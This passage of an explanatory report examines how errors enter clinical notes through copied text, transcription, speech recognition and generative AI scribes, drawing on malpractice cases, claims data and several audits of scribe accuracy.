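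Marking copied text, for example in another colour, would show Friday's resident that "Apixaban on hold" wasn't a fresh observation. The malpractice insurer CRICO recommends showing the date of the original as well. But readers might soon stop noticing the colour if half of a note is copied. Several organisations told the partnership that the feature had slowed their systems considerably. The reviewer in Grattan's study used highlighting to find copied text, but still had to compare each statement with other parts of the record to find the errors.

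A link to the source would be more useful to Friday's resident if it led to Monday's note, but it might lead to a later one. Grattan and colleagues warn that the EHR they studied may credit an intermediate author when text has passed through several notes. The resident might click on the line and see it credited to Thursday's specialist, which would make the statement look more recent and more authoritative than it was. Nobody appears to have tested whether links reduce errors.

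Hospitals have had more success in reducing the amount of copying. In *Time and Note Characteristic Effects of an Electronic Health Record Template*, copied-forward text fell from 54.7% to 32.7% of the average progress note after residents received a redesigned template. These figures measure only the amount of copying, and the text that is still copied could contain the most dangerous errors.

PSNet's *Copy and Paste* suggests letting doctors reuse a patient's past history, with attribution, but not recent findings that may change, such as a physical examination. *Reducing Copy and Paste in Progress Notes* describes a Maryland hospital that built a similar distinction into its daily note. The system copies forward only the assessment and plan and prompts the doctor to edit them, while the sections for the patient's complaints and the day's findings start blank. This should stop doctors from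 reusing yesterday's examination. But 86% of the errors in Grattan's study were in the assessment and plan, partly because a reviewer could check that section against orders and drug records. The Maryland system still copies that section, so its benefit depends on whether doctors edit the copied text when prompted.

A complete ban on copy and paste would stop the error in Ruth's notes from spreading that way, though a doctor could still retype it. Grattan and colleagues cite research linking a ban to fewer hospital readmissions, but this doesn't establish that the notes became more accurate. They add that bans haven't lasted. Steinkamp and colleagues oppose a ban without other changes because it would leave important facts scattered across old notes.

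Hospitals already train staff to copy notes carefully. American Medical News (2013) reports that Weill Cornell Medical College in New York gave every new intern and fellow guidelines that called for "extreme care" in copying. The partnership expected training to be the easiest of its recommendations to carry out. But a resident who knows the rule may still copy a note at the end of a long shift. In a survey of 143 dermatology residents, 83% admitted copying another author's account of a patient's history without confirming it with the patient. Tsou and colleagues cite this survey, but they cite no study that measured errors before and after training.

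Auditing could work better if a few doctors do most of the risky copying. In the study of VA examinations, 4.2% of authors made more than 80% of the copies, so a hospital could audit them first. Text duplication in general is too widespread for that approach, since Steinkamp's team found it among every type of author. One VA policy makes authors liable for the text they copy and sends violations to a committee for possible disciplinary action. The policy contains no evidence that this made notes more accurate.

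The most promising result comes from a neonatal intensive care unit that combined regular audits with a standard template, feedback and a teaching manual. *Standardized Neonatal ICU Progress Note Template and Feedback System* reports that compliance with seven key documentation points rose from 35% to 81%. The paper concludes that templates reduce inaccurate documentation, but a note that complies with documentation rules can still contain false statements. The unit introduced the measures together and had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the audits contributed.

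Steinkamp and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal, which is to replace the separate notes for each visit with one document that all of a patient's clinicians edit, with a history of every change. The first resident could then have corrected "Apixaban on hold" once, and nobody would have found three later notes that seemed to confirm it. If nobody corrected the line, it would still be wrong, but its date would show that it came from Monday. Some of the researchers had ties to health software companies, which may have made them more optimistic about the idea. Shared-document systems exist but aren't widely used, and their effect on errors is unknown.

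Generative scribes may also reduce copying, because they draft each note from a new conversation. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found less copied-forward text in AI-assisted emergency notes, but the researchers didn't check whether the notes were accurate. Once a doctor has signed an AI draft, colleagues can still copy its errors into later notes.

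## Harm to patients and errors found after signing

Most published error counts measure what an error could do to a patient, and researchers rarely find out whether anybody acted on it. There is plenty of evidence of errors that reviewers judged potentially harmful, much less of errors that somebody relied on in providing care, and very little of proven injuries.

The clinically significant errors that Zhou and colleagues counted were potentially harmful, as were the speech errors in the Sydney experiments, which put no patient at risk. Relias Media's *Speech Recognition Technology for EDs May Increase Malpractice Risks* describes an error that seems to have affected a patient's care. A 25-year-old woman came to an emergency department with an infected arm, and the doctor dictated that she had missed her "period". The software treated the word as a command to insert a full stop. She returned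 the next day with a worse infection, and a clinician prescribed an antibiotic that pregnant women shouldn't take. It is unclear from the account whether she was pregnant or came to any harm.

To prove that an error in a note injured a patient, somebody has to show that a clinician or patient acted on the wrong text and that the patient would otherwise have been better off. That usually takes an investigation, and the most thorough investigations tend to happen in lawsuits.

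### A dose of insulin in Alabama

In March 2008, Thomas Hospital in Fairhope, Alabama, treated Sharron Juno, a 59-year-old woman with diabetes, for a clogged dialysis port. Her doctor dictated a discharge summary that listed a dose of 8 units of Levemir, a long-acting insulin. The hospital's transcription company had passed its work to subcontractors in India, whose transcript gave the dose as 80 units.

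Rubin, Russell and Cohn, in *Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal*, explain how the wrong dose became an order. Juno was going to a rehabilitation facility, which needed admission paperwork. The nurse preparing it couldn't get the hospital's medication form because the records department was scanning it. The nurse instead copied the drugs from the transcribed summary, which the doctor had neither reviewed nor signed, onto an order form that had his signature. The order for 80 units therefore looked valid to the facility's staff.

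They gave Juno the insulin on 19 March, the day after she left the hospital. Her heart stopped, and although staff resuscitated her, she never regained consciousness. She died on 27 March. These dates come from PR Newswire's *Jury Holds Hospital & Transcription Company Responsible for Fatal Medication Error* (2012), a press release by the family's lawyers.

On 13 December 2012, a jury awarded the family $140 million. Their lawyer had suggested half that amount, according to Business Alabama's *Top Dollar Jury Awards*. Associated Press' *alabama hospital pays damages for patient death* (2012) confirms the tenfold overdose and the size of the judgment, and reports that the hospital called the verdict excessive and planned to appeal. The hospital, the US transcription company and one of the subcontractors later settled confidentially, so the amount the family received isn't public.

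The accounts of the trial describe workers in India transcribing the doctor's dictation, and Business Alabama refers to a transcriptionist who misheard it. The Joint Commission's *Speech recognition technology translates to patient risk* (2015) presents the case as one involving speech recognition. On this evidence, the error came from human transcription, and the case shouldn't count as a death caused by speech recognition.

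The case also shows that using transcriptionists doesn't guarantee an accurate note. Outsourcing saved the hospital two cents a line, but witnesses testified that the Indian firms worked to lower accuracy standards than American ones. According to the family's lawyers, the US company's own staff had complained about the quality of the work, and nobody in the United States checked the transcripts for critical errors before the hospital received them.

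The doctor's signature was supposed to be the next check, but the hospital used the text before he had seen it. Even a careful doctor might have signed too late, because many take a day or so to sign and Juno received the insulin the day after her discharge. The nurse and the staff at the facility saw the dose, but none of them questioned it. Rubin and colleagues point out that a quick look in a drug reference might have prompted somebody to call a doctor or pharmacist.

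*Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* (Ghaith, Moore and colleagues, 2022) describes another case with a wrong dose. A hospital patient with a history of seizures received 150 mg of the epilepsy drug Keppra instead of 1,500 mg, and had a seizure that caused permanent neurological damage. The court awarded $11.2 million. The paper attributes the wrong dose only to "a similar error" to the one in Juno's case, so it's unclear whether a person or software made the error.

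In a third case, a patient with low potassium went home with written instructions for high potassium. Staff had told her to take more of her potassium supplement, but she trusted the written instructions, took less, and had a cardiac arrest at home. Ghaith and colleagues group this error with others such as choosing the wrong item from a menu, so speech recognition probably didn't cause it. But speech recognition could make the same error, since it has confused "hypothyroidism" with "hyperthyroidism", which sound as alike as "hypokalaemia" and "hyperkalaemia".

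### What insurers' claims contain

Malpractice insurers' reviewers record which factors contributed to each claim, so their files allow a rough count of how often notes injure people, which individual cases can't provide. Topaz, Schaffer and colleagues (2018), in *Medical Malpractice Trends*, looked for speech recognition errors in such claims. Ranum, in *EHRs Continue to Lead to Medical Malpractice Suits*, reports figures from The Doctors Company, a US insurer. CRICO, which insures Harvard's hospitals, has analysed cases in Candello, its national claims database.

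| Source | Claims examined | Contributing factor | Claims with that factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 51,000 closed claims | Speech recognition errors | 9 (about 1 in 5,700) |
| Ranum | Claims closed 2010–2018 | Any EHR problem | 216 (1.1%) |
| Ranum | The same claims | Copied or pre-filled text | 29 (about 1 in 700) |
| CRICO | Cases closed 2017–2021 | Any EHR problem | About 1% |
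| CRICO | The same cases | Copied or pre-filled text | About 1 in 300 |

Copying appears in claims more often than speech recognition does, but that doesn't mean it is more dangerous. Far more notes may contain copied text than dictated text. The copying figures also include text from templates, and the claims come from different insurers and years.

The nine speech recognition cases are also weaker evidence than they look. Li Zhou, who worked on the study, told Relias Media that the technology had contributed to these cases but had not directly caused the harm. The researchers found that such cases had become more common, but so had the use of speech recognition. Topaz said the researchers couldn't be certain how far the errors reflected careless documentation. A doctor who signs a note without reading it may also be careless in other ways that matter more to the patient.

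Among EHR-related claims from 2011 to 2015, CRICO's *Malpractice Risks Associated with Electronic Health Records* reports high-severity outcomes in 39% of outpatient cases, 45% of inpatient cases and 57% of emergency department cases. Few people sue over a minor injury, so these percentages would greatly exaggerate the danger of an ordinary error in a note.

The payments are also hard to interpret. In CRICO's *Copy and Paste Risk*, cases involving a user's mistake with the EHR ended in a payment about 23% more often than cases without one. Copying raised the chance by about another 18% compared with other EHR cases. This may partly reflect how bad a copied note looks in court. Ghaith and colleagues describe a template that records movement in all four limbs of a patient with an amputation. The mistake may not have affected the patient's care, but a lawyer can use it to persuade a jury that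 the doctor was careless.

### Injuries after copied text

In the clearest case of harm from copying, an 85-year-old woman with diabetes and nerve damage saw a podiatrist about a blister on her toe. His note stated that she "walks regularly", which he had copied from a note from five years earlier. She had since become unsteady and was supposed to use a cane, but she disliked using it in public and had left it at home. The podiatrist gave her a boot that took the weight off the blister. She fell on the way to her car, broke bones in her spine, developed pneumonia in hospital and died.

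CRICO's claims manager, Amy Germond, said the boot was standard treatment for the blister, but that the podiatrist might have told the patient to put it on at home if he had known she was unsteady. The copied sentence is therefore a plausible cause of the fall, but not the only possible one, because he could also have watched her walk.

In another CRICO case, a doctor copied a patient's history and drug list from an earlier note that didn't mention amiodarone, a heart drug the patient was already taking. The patient later developed amiodarone toxicity. The case summary doesn't include exactly how this happened, but a second prescription for amiodarone would explain it.

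Copying was probably more a symptom than a cause in two of Ranum's cases. In one, a 38-year-old man saw a doctor about breathlessness and dizziness. The doctor ordered no tests, and the man died five days later from a blood clot in the lung. The progress note was identical to one from three months earlier, including the old vital signs and spelling mistakes. Experts questioned whether the doctor had assessed the patient properly. If the doctor hadn't, typing a fresh note might not have saved the man, although writing down new findings might have made the doctor think again.

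The other patient had a malformed blood vessel in the neck and was getting weaker. Nurses and a physical therapist recorded the weakness, but the physician copied the same note unchanged for four days. The therapist eventually contacted the physician and asked for a neurologist. The patient had surgery but was left partly paralysed in all four limbs. Reviewers criticised both the copying and the delay, and it's hard to separate their effects. The physician may never have noticed the weakness, or may have known about it and failed to act.

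### Why claims and incident reports miss injuries

According to ECRI, health IT contributed to about 118 (3.5%) of 3,375 events involving permanent harm or death that hospitals reported to the Joint Commission. The health IT category covers much more than notes, including faulty ordering systems, so this figure isn't a count of injuries from dictated or copied text.

The low numbers in claims and incident reports are weak evidence that notes are safe. Before a faulty note can appear in a claim, the patient has to suspect that something went wrong, find a lawyer and persuade the lawyer that the case is worth the cost. Juno's lawyer spent four years on her case. Localio and colleagues (1991), cited by Topaz and colleagues, found that fewer than 2% of patients injured through negligence in New York hospitals had made a claim.

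Hospital staff may also choose not to report errors. *A 12-year analysis of closed medical malpractice claims*, a study from Taiwan, notes that fear of lawsuits makes doctors report fewer adverse events. However, *Malpractice Claims and Incident Reporting* found that unreported events were practically irrelevant at a large hospital in Rome. It compared 843 claims with 1,919 incident reports, applying a method insurers use to estimate losses nobody has reported yet. That method works best for events that somebody will eventually report, so it would probably miss an injury that everybody attributed to the patient's illness.

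Errors that read fluently are especially likely to go unnoticed. If a missing "no" leads to the wrong treatment, an investigator will find a normal sentence in the note that seems to justify that treatment. Without the recording, the investigator may blame the doctor's judgement and never suspect the software.

An invented calculation shows how potentially harmful errors can be common while claims are rare. Suppose a health system signs a million dictated notes a year, and 8% contain a clinically significant error, as in the study by Zhou and colleagues. That makes 80,000 notes. Suppose also that:

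- somebody relies on the wrong statement in one of every 20 of these notes (4,000);
- no later check catches the mistake in a tenth of those cases (400);
- a tenth of those patients come to harm (40).

If one in 2,000 of the 80,000 flawed notes injured a patient, 40 patients would be injured each year. That would be a serious problem, though far smaller than if every flawed note were counted as an injury. If 2% of the injured patients made a claim, the insurer would see less than one claim a year. Nobody knows the real values for the last three steps.

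The harm from an error probably also varies a great deal between patients. Graber, Siegal and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Electronic health record–related events in medical malpractice claims* that the likelihood of harm seemed to depend more on the patient's situation than on the type of error. Their 248 cases made up less than 1% of CRICO's database, according to Health Data Management's *Health IT mistakes can hurt patient safety*. If their conclusion is right, a reviewer who sees only the wrong sentence can't predict very well whom it will hurt. Listing an unneeded cane in a healthy 30-year-old's notes would do nothing, but leaving one out mattered a lot to the podiatrist's patient.

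### Who notices after the signature

Patients are well placed to notice mistakes about their own history. The Joint Commission cites a survey by Bell and colleagues (2020), *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*. About one in five patients who had read their notes reported a mistake, and about 40% of those patients thought it was serious. Among the mistakes that patients considered very serious, wrong diagnoses and wrong medical histories were the most common.

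The researchers didn't check the patients' reports against the visits, and some patients may have objected to a diagnosis that was correct. Only about a fifth of the people invited responded, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to respond. Patients will also have missed errors, particularly in technical passages. Ruth would know whether she had agreed to stop taking ibuprofen, but she might not notice a wrong creatinine result.

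Even patients who notice an error may struggle to get it corrected. Ghaith and colleagues describe a woman whose doctor recorded a history of substance abuse, although she denied it and provided proof. The statement stayed in her record, and an insurer refused her life insurance because of it. A court awarded her $1.5 million. Clinical reviewers could easily overlook this kind of harm because the false history may not have affected her treatment.

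Other clinicians tend to find an error when it conflicts with the patient in front of them. In one of Ranum's cases, a doctor meant to order Flonase, a nasal spray, for an elderly woman. He typed "FLO", and the EHR selected Flomax, a drug for an enlarged prostate that can lower blood pressure. Two weeks later she went to an emergency department feeling dizzy, and the doctor there discovered the mistake. The physical therapist in the paralysis case could also see from the patient that "no change" in the record was wrong. Both patients had got worse by the time the clinicians found the errors.

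Pharmacists have less information, because they usually check a prescription without having heard the consultation. They should be good at catching an unusual dose, a dangerous combination or a drug that doesn't fit the diagnosis. They are much less likely to notice a symptom missing from the note, or a swap between two ordinary doses, such as 75 mg and 300 mg of aspirin. Coders look for the diagnoses and procedures that support a bill. They might query a note that mentions the left knee in one place and the right in another, but they have no reason to question a false statement that supports the bill. These are inferences from what each group can see and don't show how many errors either group catches.

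Lawyers may be the most thorough readers of clinical notes. Juno's case first looked like a mistake in giving a drug, but her family's lawyer thought 80 units was far too high and traced the number back to the transcript. He took 47 depositions from people in eight states. No hospital could check its ordinary notes that thoroughly, and his investigation came too late to help Juno.

### Claims over generative scribes

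As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly established case in which a generative scribe's error physically injured a patient, and no malpractice ruling over such an error. Some cases may not be public, because hospitals and insurers often settle confidentially. It is also early to expect verdicts, since Juno's family waited almost five years for theirs and most doctors who use generative scribes started more recently than that.

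Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found that AI scribes had put wrong drug names and diagnoses in patients' records, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is a good reason to investigate, but a wrong drug name in a record doesn't show that anybody took the wrong drug. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reports warnings that hard-to-detect errors could lead to medical mistakes and lawsuits, but these are predictions.

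In MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* (2026), a physician assistant on medical leave for a serious illness describes a different kind of harm. The patient reports finding several errors in notes that AI scribes had drafted, including wrong start dates for symptoms and new problems recorded as long-standing. Other clinicians had copied the errors into later notes. The patient wrote that the record was now under scrutiny and that the errors were "creating so many hurdles" to medical leave. The story comes from an anonymous Reddit post, and nobody has published the notes, so it remains an allegation. It is believable, though, because an insurer may treat an illness very differently if the record suggests it began years earlier.

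A recording could settle a dispute like this, but patients may not be able to obtain it. The American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington judge considered exam-room audio administrative material, much like a doctor's handwritten notes. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* describes a patient's legal fight for the recording of a telehealth visit and may concern the same case. Neither article concerns an injury. But if other courts take the same view, a patient who believes a scribe's note is wrong may be unable to prove it, even while the recording still exists.

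## What generative scribes get wrong

The patient on medical leave complained that AI drafts described new problems as long-standing, which doesn't seem to result from a misheard word. Dictation software only has to transcribe the doctor's words correctly. A generative scribe also has to select which parts of a conversation belong in the note and infer what the speakers meant, and it can do either badly even with a perfect transcript.

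### From the microphone to the draft

Cardiologists at OLVG, an Amsterdam hospital, use a scribe that Epic built into its EHR. As Meijer and de Jong (2026) explain in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, the doctor asks for the patient's consent and taps a phone, which serves as the microphone. After the visit, the phone uploads the audio, and a draft appears in the record 15 to 60 seconds later. The system keeps the audio for a week. To produce the draft, the software must transcribe the audio, select what matters, summarise it and arrange it under headings. A language model may do the last three steps together, so it can be hard to tell from a faulty note which of those steps went wrong.

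An audio recording misses whatever nobody says aloud. If a patient points to the inside of her knee and says "it hurts here", the recording won't contain the location, though a doctor dictating afterwards would know it. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026) tested a scribe on 100 simulated conversations about patients' medicines. The scribe left out 10 of 2,160 details when it had video and 358 when it had only sound. Without video, its accuracy on the strength and form of each medicine fell from 97% to 28%. These conversations depended heavily on what people could see, so a scribe with only sound would probably miss less in an ordinary visit.

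The Amsterdam scribe transcribed pantoprazole, which reduces stomach acid, as "plantenzorg", the Dutch for plant care. It transcribed nebivolol, a blood pressure drug, as a statement that the patient reported "no fun". The first error is absurd, but a reader could take the second as a sign of low mood.

Recognisers can also invent text, and OpenAI's Whisper became notorious for this in 2024. A team led by Allison Koenecke of Cornell University reported invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the recordings it tested, more often when speakers left long silences. The Associated Press then reported that Nabla had built its medical scribe on Whisper. Koenecke's team tested old software, but Whisper still invented text in tests that O'Kane and colleagues published in 2025 and 2026.

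*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 recorded rehabilitation sessions with the notes that the therapists wrote. The notes contained about one word for every 13 spoken. A doctor who dictates selects what to include before the software receives anything, whereas a generative scribe makes that selection itself.

Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, tested six scribes from Canadian primary care. All six produced good or excellent notes, but they repeatedly left out information, and small talk and extra speakers affected their accuracy. Not every gap is a scribe error, because a therapist's note can contain facts that nobody said aloud. Hossain's team counted these separately.

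The model then has to summarize what it has selected, which involves inferring what people meant. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of errors at this step. One draft recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Another reduced an instruction to continue a drug under certain conditions to "take for one month". At OLVG, after a patient described a history of cancer, the cardiologist's draft advised continuing chemotherapy. Ruth refuses to stop taking ibuprofen but agrees to come back in a week, and a model could easily merge the two and write that she agreed with the plan.

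Some statements have no source. In *The double-edged sword*, Dawood (2025), a London doctor training in general practice, describes a summary in which the patient was to continue taking Prozac. Nobody had mentioned Prozac in the consultation. It wasn't in the scribe's transcript either, so speech recognition hadn't caused the error.

When a scribe drafts a note, the heading it puts a sentence under can change what the sentence means. "Swollen knee" is the patient's complaint under the history and the doctor's finding under the examination. Some scribes also fill in details from the patient's record. If a doctor at OLVG says "diuretic", the scribe can find the prescription and write "furosemide 20 mg once daily". This makes the note more precise, but if the medication list is out of date, the draft could include a dose that nobody mentioned and the patient no longer takes.

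### One note in three

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audit such errors in much more detail in *One note in three*. They put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes. Real clinicians had recorded 57 of the consultations in Britain with actors as patients, and another 45 were simulated American clinic visits. The researchers wrote the other 40 and planted traps in 30 of them. They call the products Scribes A, B and C and won't identify them.

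AI models did most of the checking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times, usually for one kind of error at a time, and suggested 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each compared these with the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject any suggestion they could reasonably defend rejecting. A third model settled disagreements.

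This left 618 findings in 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified failure. The number of separate errors is lower, perhaps 265, because different searches often found the same one. The table shows some of the main groups.

| Type of failure | Findings | Consultations affected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medicines | 111 | 33 | The note halved the dose of paracetamol |
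| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A patient with an inaudible name became "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| Working diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, but the note contained only the advice |
| Invented calendar dates | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" became 9 August 2026 |
| Remote consultation written up as an examination | 42 | 10 | A telephone note described a rash as if the doctor had seen it |
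| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | The note recorded a heart tracing that the patient still had to book |
| Withdrawn treatment recorded as given | 11 | 1 | The note recorded a thumb splint that the doctor had just ruled out |

Two of the three products wrote physical examination findings into their notes of telephone calls. In the call about the rash, the clinician had said that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The next doctor would read the patient's own description as something a colleague had observed, and might see less need to examine the patient.

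Generative scribes can make errors that dictation software wouldn't. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately corrected this to a wrist brace, but two of the scribes recorded that the splint had been applied. Dictation software would have typed both the proposal and the correction, and a reader could have seen that the second replaced the first. All 11 findings come from this one consultation, so they show that such errors can happen but not how often.

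Some of the medication errors could have been dangerous. A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack. Another note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, instead of ibuprofen.

The test was unusually hard in one respect, because the scribes had no patient record to consult. A hospital scribe would often already have the patient's name, sex and appointment date. Without the findings about invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%. The planted traps don't seem to have inflated the result, since notes from the consultations with traps had a failure rate of 18.3%, compared with 43.4% for the British recordings.

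Rates for individual products ranged from 21.3% for Scribe A to 42.3% for Scribe C, but the comparison isn't fair because Scribe A received a transcript of each consultation, while the other two worked from audio. Scribe A also wrote two notes per consultation, which lowers the overall rate.

Two clinicians checked small samples of the findings. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 she saw. The researchers had mixed in 13 suggestions that the AI panel had rejected, and the clinicians judged those to be real errors too. The samples can't show whether the panel rejected many genuine errors or clinicians tend to agree when shown a suspected error.

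The researchers work at Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools. The company benefits if hospitals believe that scribes make many errors and that error rates are hard to measure. However, it had no outside funding for the study, and the team used none of its commercial products to measure the errors. The team has published its findings, prompts and software, so others can repeat the method, but they can't check the figures for each product because the scribes' notes aren't public.

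### How one instruction changed the count

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their result depended on the reviewer's instructions. They changed the instructions and had Claude Opus 5 judge 1,295 of the suggested errors, from 115 notes, again with the same notes, transcripts and settings.

The original instruction required the model to reject a suggestion when uncertain or when rejecting it was at all defensible. The new one required it to uphold a suggestion if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, even if the point was minor or arguable. The share of suggestions upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

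| Reviewer and instruction | Suggested errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient towards suggestions | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The count changed so much because the two instructions set different standards for upholding a suggested error. Suppose a scribe files Ruth's nosebleeds under her past medical history. A strict reviewer can argue that the note mentions them and reject the suggested error. A reviewer who asks whether the note needs correcting will uphold the error, because a colleague looking for current symptoms could miss the nosebleeds. In the sample, the strict panel upheld 4.3% of suggested errors involving text under the wrong heading, and the model with the new instruction upheld 88.5%.

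Errors in doses and measurements are less open to dispute because a reviewer can compare two numbers. Across the whole study, the strict panel upheld 32% of suggested errors of this kind. It upheld only 6% of suggested omissions, because a reviewer has to decide whether the missing fact belonged in the note.

Both 9.3% and 79.0% are shares of the errors that a model had already suggested, so neither is the scribes' error rate. The share of whole notes with a failure varies just as widely. It could be 28% or 97% of the same 115 notes, and there is no answer key to show which is closer to the truth. Zhou and colleagues had less of this problem because they could check the words of a dictated note against the recording.

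For the same reason, the 31.3% doesn't show that scribes are safer than dictation software, even though 64% of the uncorrected drafts in the study by Zhou and colleagues had a clinically significant error. A different reviewer could reverse the ranking. A hospital comparing two suppliers' error rates would also learn little unless the same reviewer had checked both products under the same instructions.

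### Why estimates of omissions differ

Omissions make up most errors in some studies and less than a quarter in others. The studies used different reviewers, and several calculated their percentages from different totals.

Taylor and colleagues asked 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, to check AI-drafted notes from their own visits in July and August 2024. The researchers counted as an omission anything the physician would have included in a note written without AI. The physicians rated 356 drafts, typically about four hours after the visit, and 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error they thought posed a serious risk if left uncorrected. The physicians worked largely from memory, so they probably missed omissions of details they had themselves forgotten. All had volunteered to try the scribe, which may also have affected their ratings.

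For *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) turned 11 real consultations into scripts. Medical residents read the doctor's part aloud while one of two commercial scribes recorded, then checked the scribe's draft note for errors. They found 127 errors across 31 of the 44 drafts.

For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had 50 doctors label 12,999 sentences in notes written by language models. The researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes a generative scribe, so they had an interest in finding a low error rate.

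Ontario's tests counted how many AI scribes made errors. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Auditor General of Ontario, 2026) reports that evaluators found inaccuracies in notes from most of the scribes the province had approved. *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026) reports that the tests used simulated conversations. Nine of the 20 scribes invented content, such as a referral for therapy, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) adds that 30% left out information and that the results apply to tools in use up to summer 2025.

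| Study | Who looked for errors | Omissions | Added or invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | The physician who saw the patient | 18% of notes | 11.5% of notes |
| Biro and colleagues, product A | Residents who had read the script aloud | 83% of errors | 4% of errors |
| Biro and colleagues, product B | The same | 54% of errors | 11% of errors |
| Fox and colleagues | AI models with the transcript | 23% of findings | 29% of findings |
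| Asgari and colleagues | Doctors labelling sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 1.47% of note sentences |
| Ontario | Clinical and technical staff | 30% of products | 45% of products |

The share of errors that are omissions depends on how many other errors there are. The two products in Biro's study made nearly the same number of errors, 66 and 61. Product A made 55 omissions and 11 other errors, while product B made 33 omissions and 28 other errors. Product B therefore left out less but made more errors in what it wrote, and a hospital could reasonably prefer either.

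The share in Fox's study is probably low in large part because its reviewers were strict. They also treated a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note, which accounted for 10 of 40 rejected omissions that the team re-examined. The two studies are much closer when compared by the share of notes with omissions, the measure Taylor and colleagues used. That share was 15.4% in Fox's study and 18% in Taylor's. The methods were so different that the similarity may be a coincidence.

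Asgari's figures are much lower than the others, but they are rates per sentence, and a note has many sentences. If 1.47% of sentences contained a hallucination and these fell at random, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one. Real hallucinations may cluster in a few notes, which would make the share of affected notes smaller.

### Whether people write better notes

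These counts don't show whether a doctor would have done better. Reddy and colleagues compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human note takers on five standardised cases from the VA, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing which were AI-written. HealthDay (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was widest for a patient with back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. The scribes were weakest on thoroughness, which fits the evidence on omissions.

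These were quality scores, though, and a note can lose points for being disorganised without containing a false statement. The scale may also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 220 emergency notes were each rated twice on the scale that Reddy's team adapted, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.07. The human note takers worked from recordings, so the result may not apply to a doctor who is also looking after the patient.

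Doctors' own notes contain unsupported statements too. In a comparison by one scribe vendor, also cited by Fox and colleagues, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) conclude in *AI Scribes* that nobody yet knows how safe scribes are compared with other ways of taking notes.

### Errors that start with an interpreter

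A scribe can also copy a mistake from the conversation into the record. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues wrote five consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient or parent, with 20 errors scripted for the interpreter. Three medical students acted out the consultations. One scribe's notes included 11 of the errors, and another's included 12.

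Most of these errors were in the interpreter's English versions of what the patient had said. One scribe passed on eight of the ten errors of that kind and three of the ten in the opposite direction, while the other passed on all ten and two. A doctor who didn't speak Spanish would have written down many of the same errors, so the problem isn't entirely new. Using a scribe had an advantage in one scene, where the interpreter left out a child's wheezing and one of the scribes recovered it from the parent's Spanish.

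But a scribe can also combine what was said in the two languages into a false statement. In another scene, the clinician asked about bright red blood and black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. The interpreter asked only about the red blood, and the patient said no. Both notes recorded that the patient had neither. The clinician would probably approve that sentence, because it matches the question and answer they remember.

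The reverse can happen with instructions. The clinician advised two Tylenol tablets every six hours, the interpreter told the patient every four, and both notes recorded six. The researchers counted this as an interpreting error that the scribes did not pass on. But the patient might take up to 50% more than the record shows, and a later doctor would have no reason to suspect it.

The study had only 20 errors, all scripted, and tested the scribes as they were in August 2025. Some cases were hard to classify. If the false denials count as hallucinations by the scribe rather than the interpreter's errors, the totals fall to 9 and 11. The researchers didn't examine the scribes' transcripts, so they couldn't tell whether speech recognition or the language model had lost the Spanish.

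### What patients noticed in England

Healthwatch England collected 44 accounts of AI scribes and commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). Several patients found errors that a health professional had missed. One, who worked in health care, noticed a wrong diagnosis in a summary and eventually had it corrected. A patient with a communication disability said the notes didn't match what they had meant to say.

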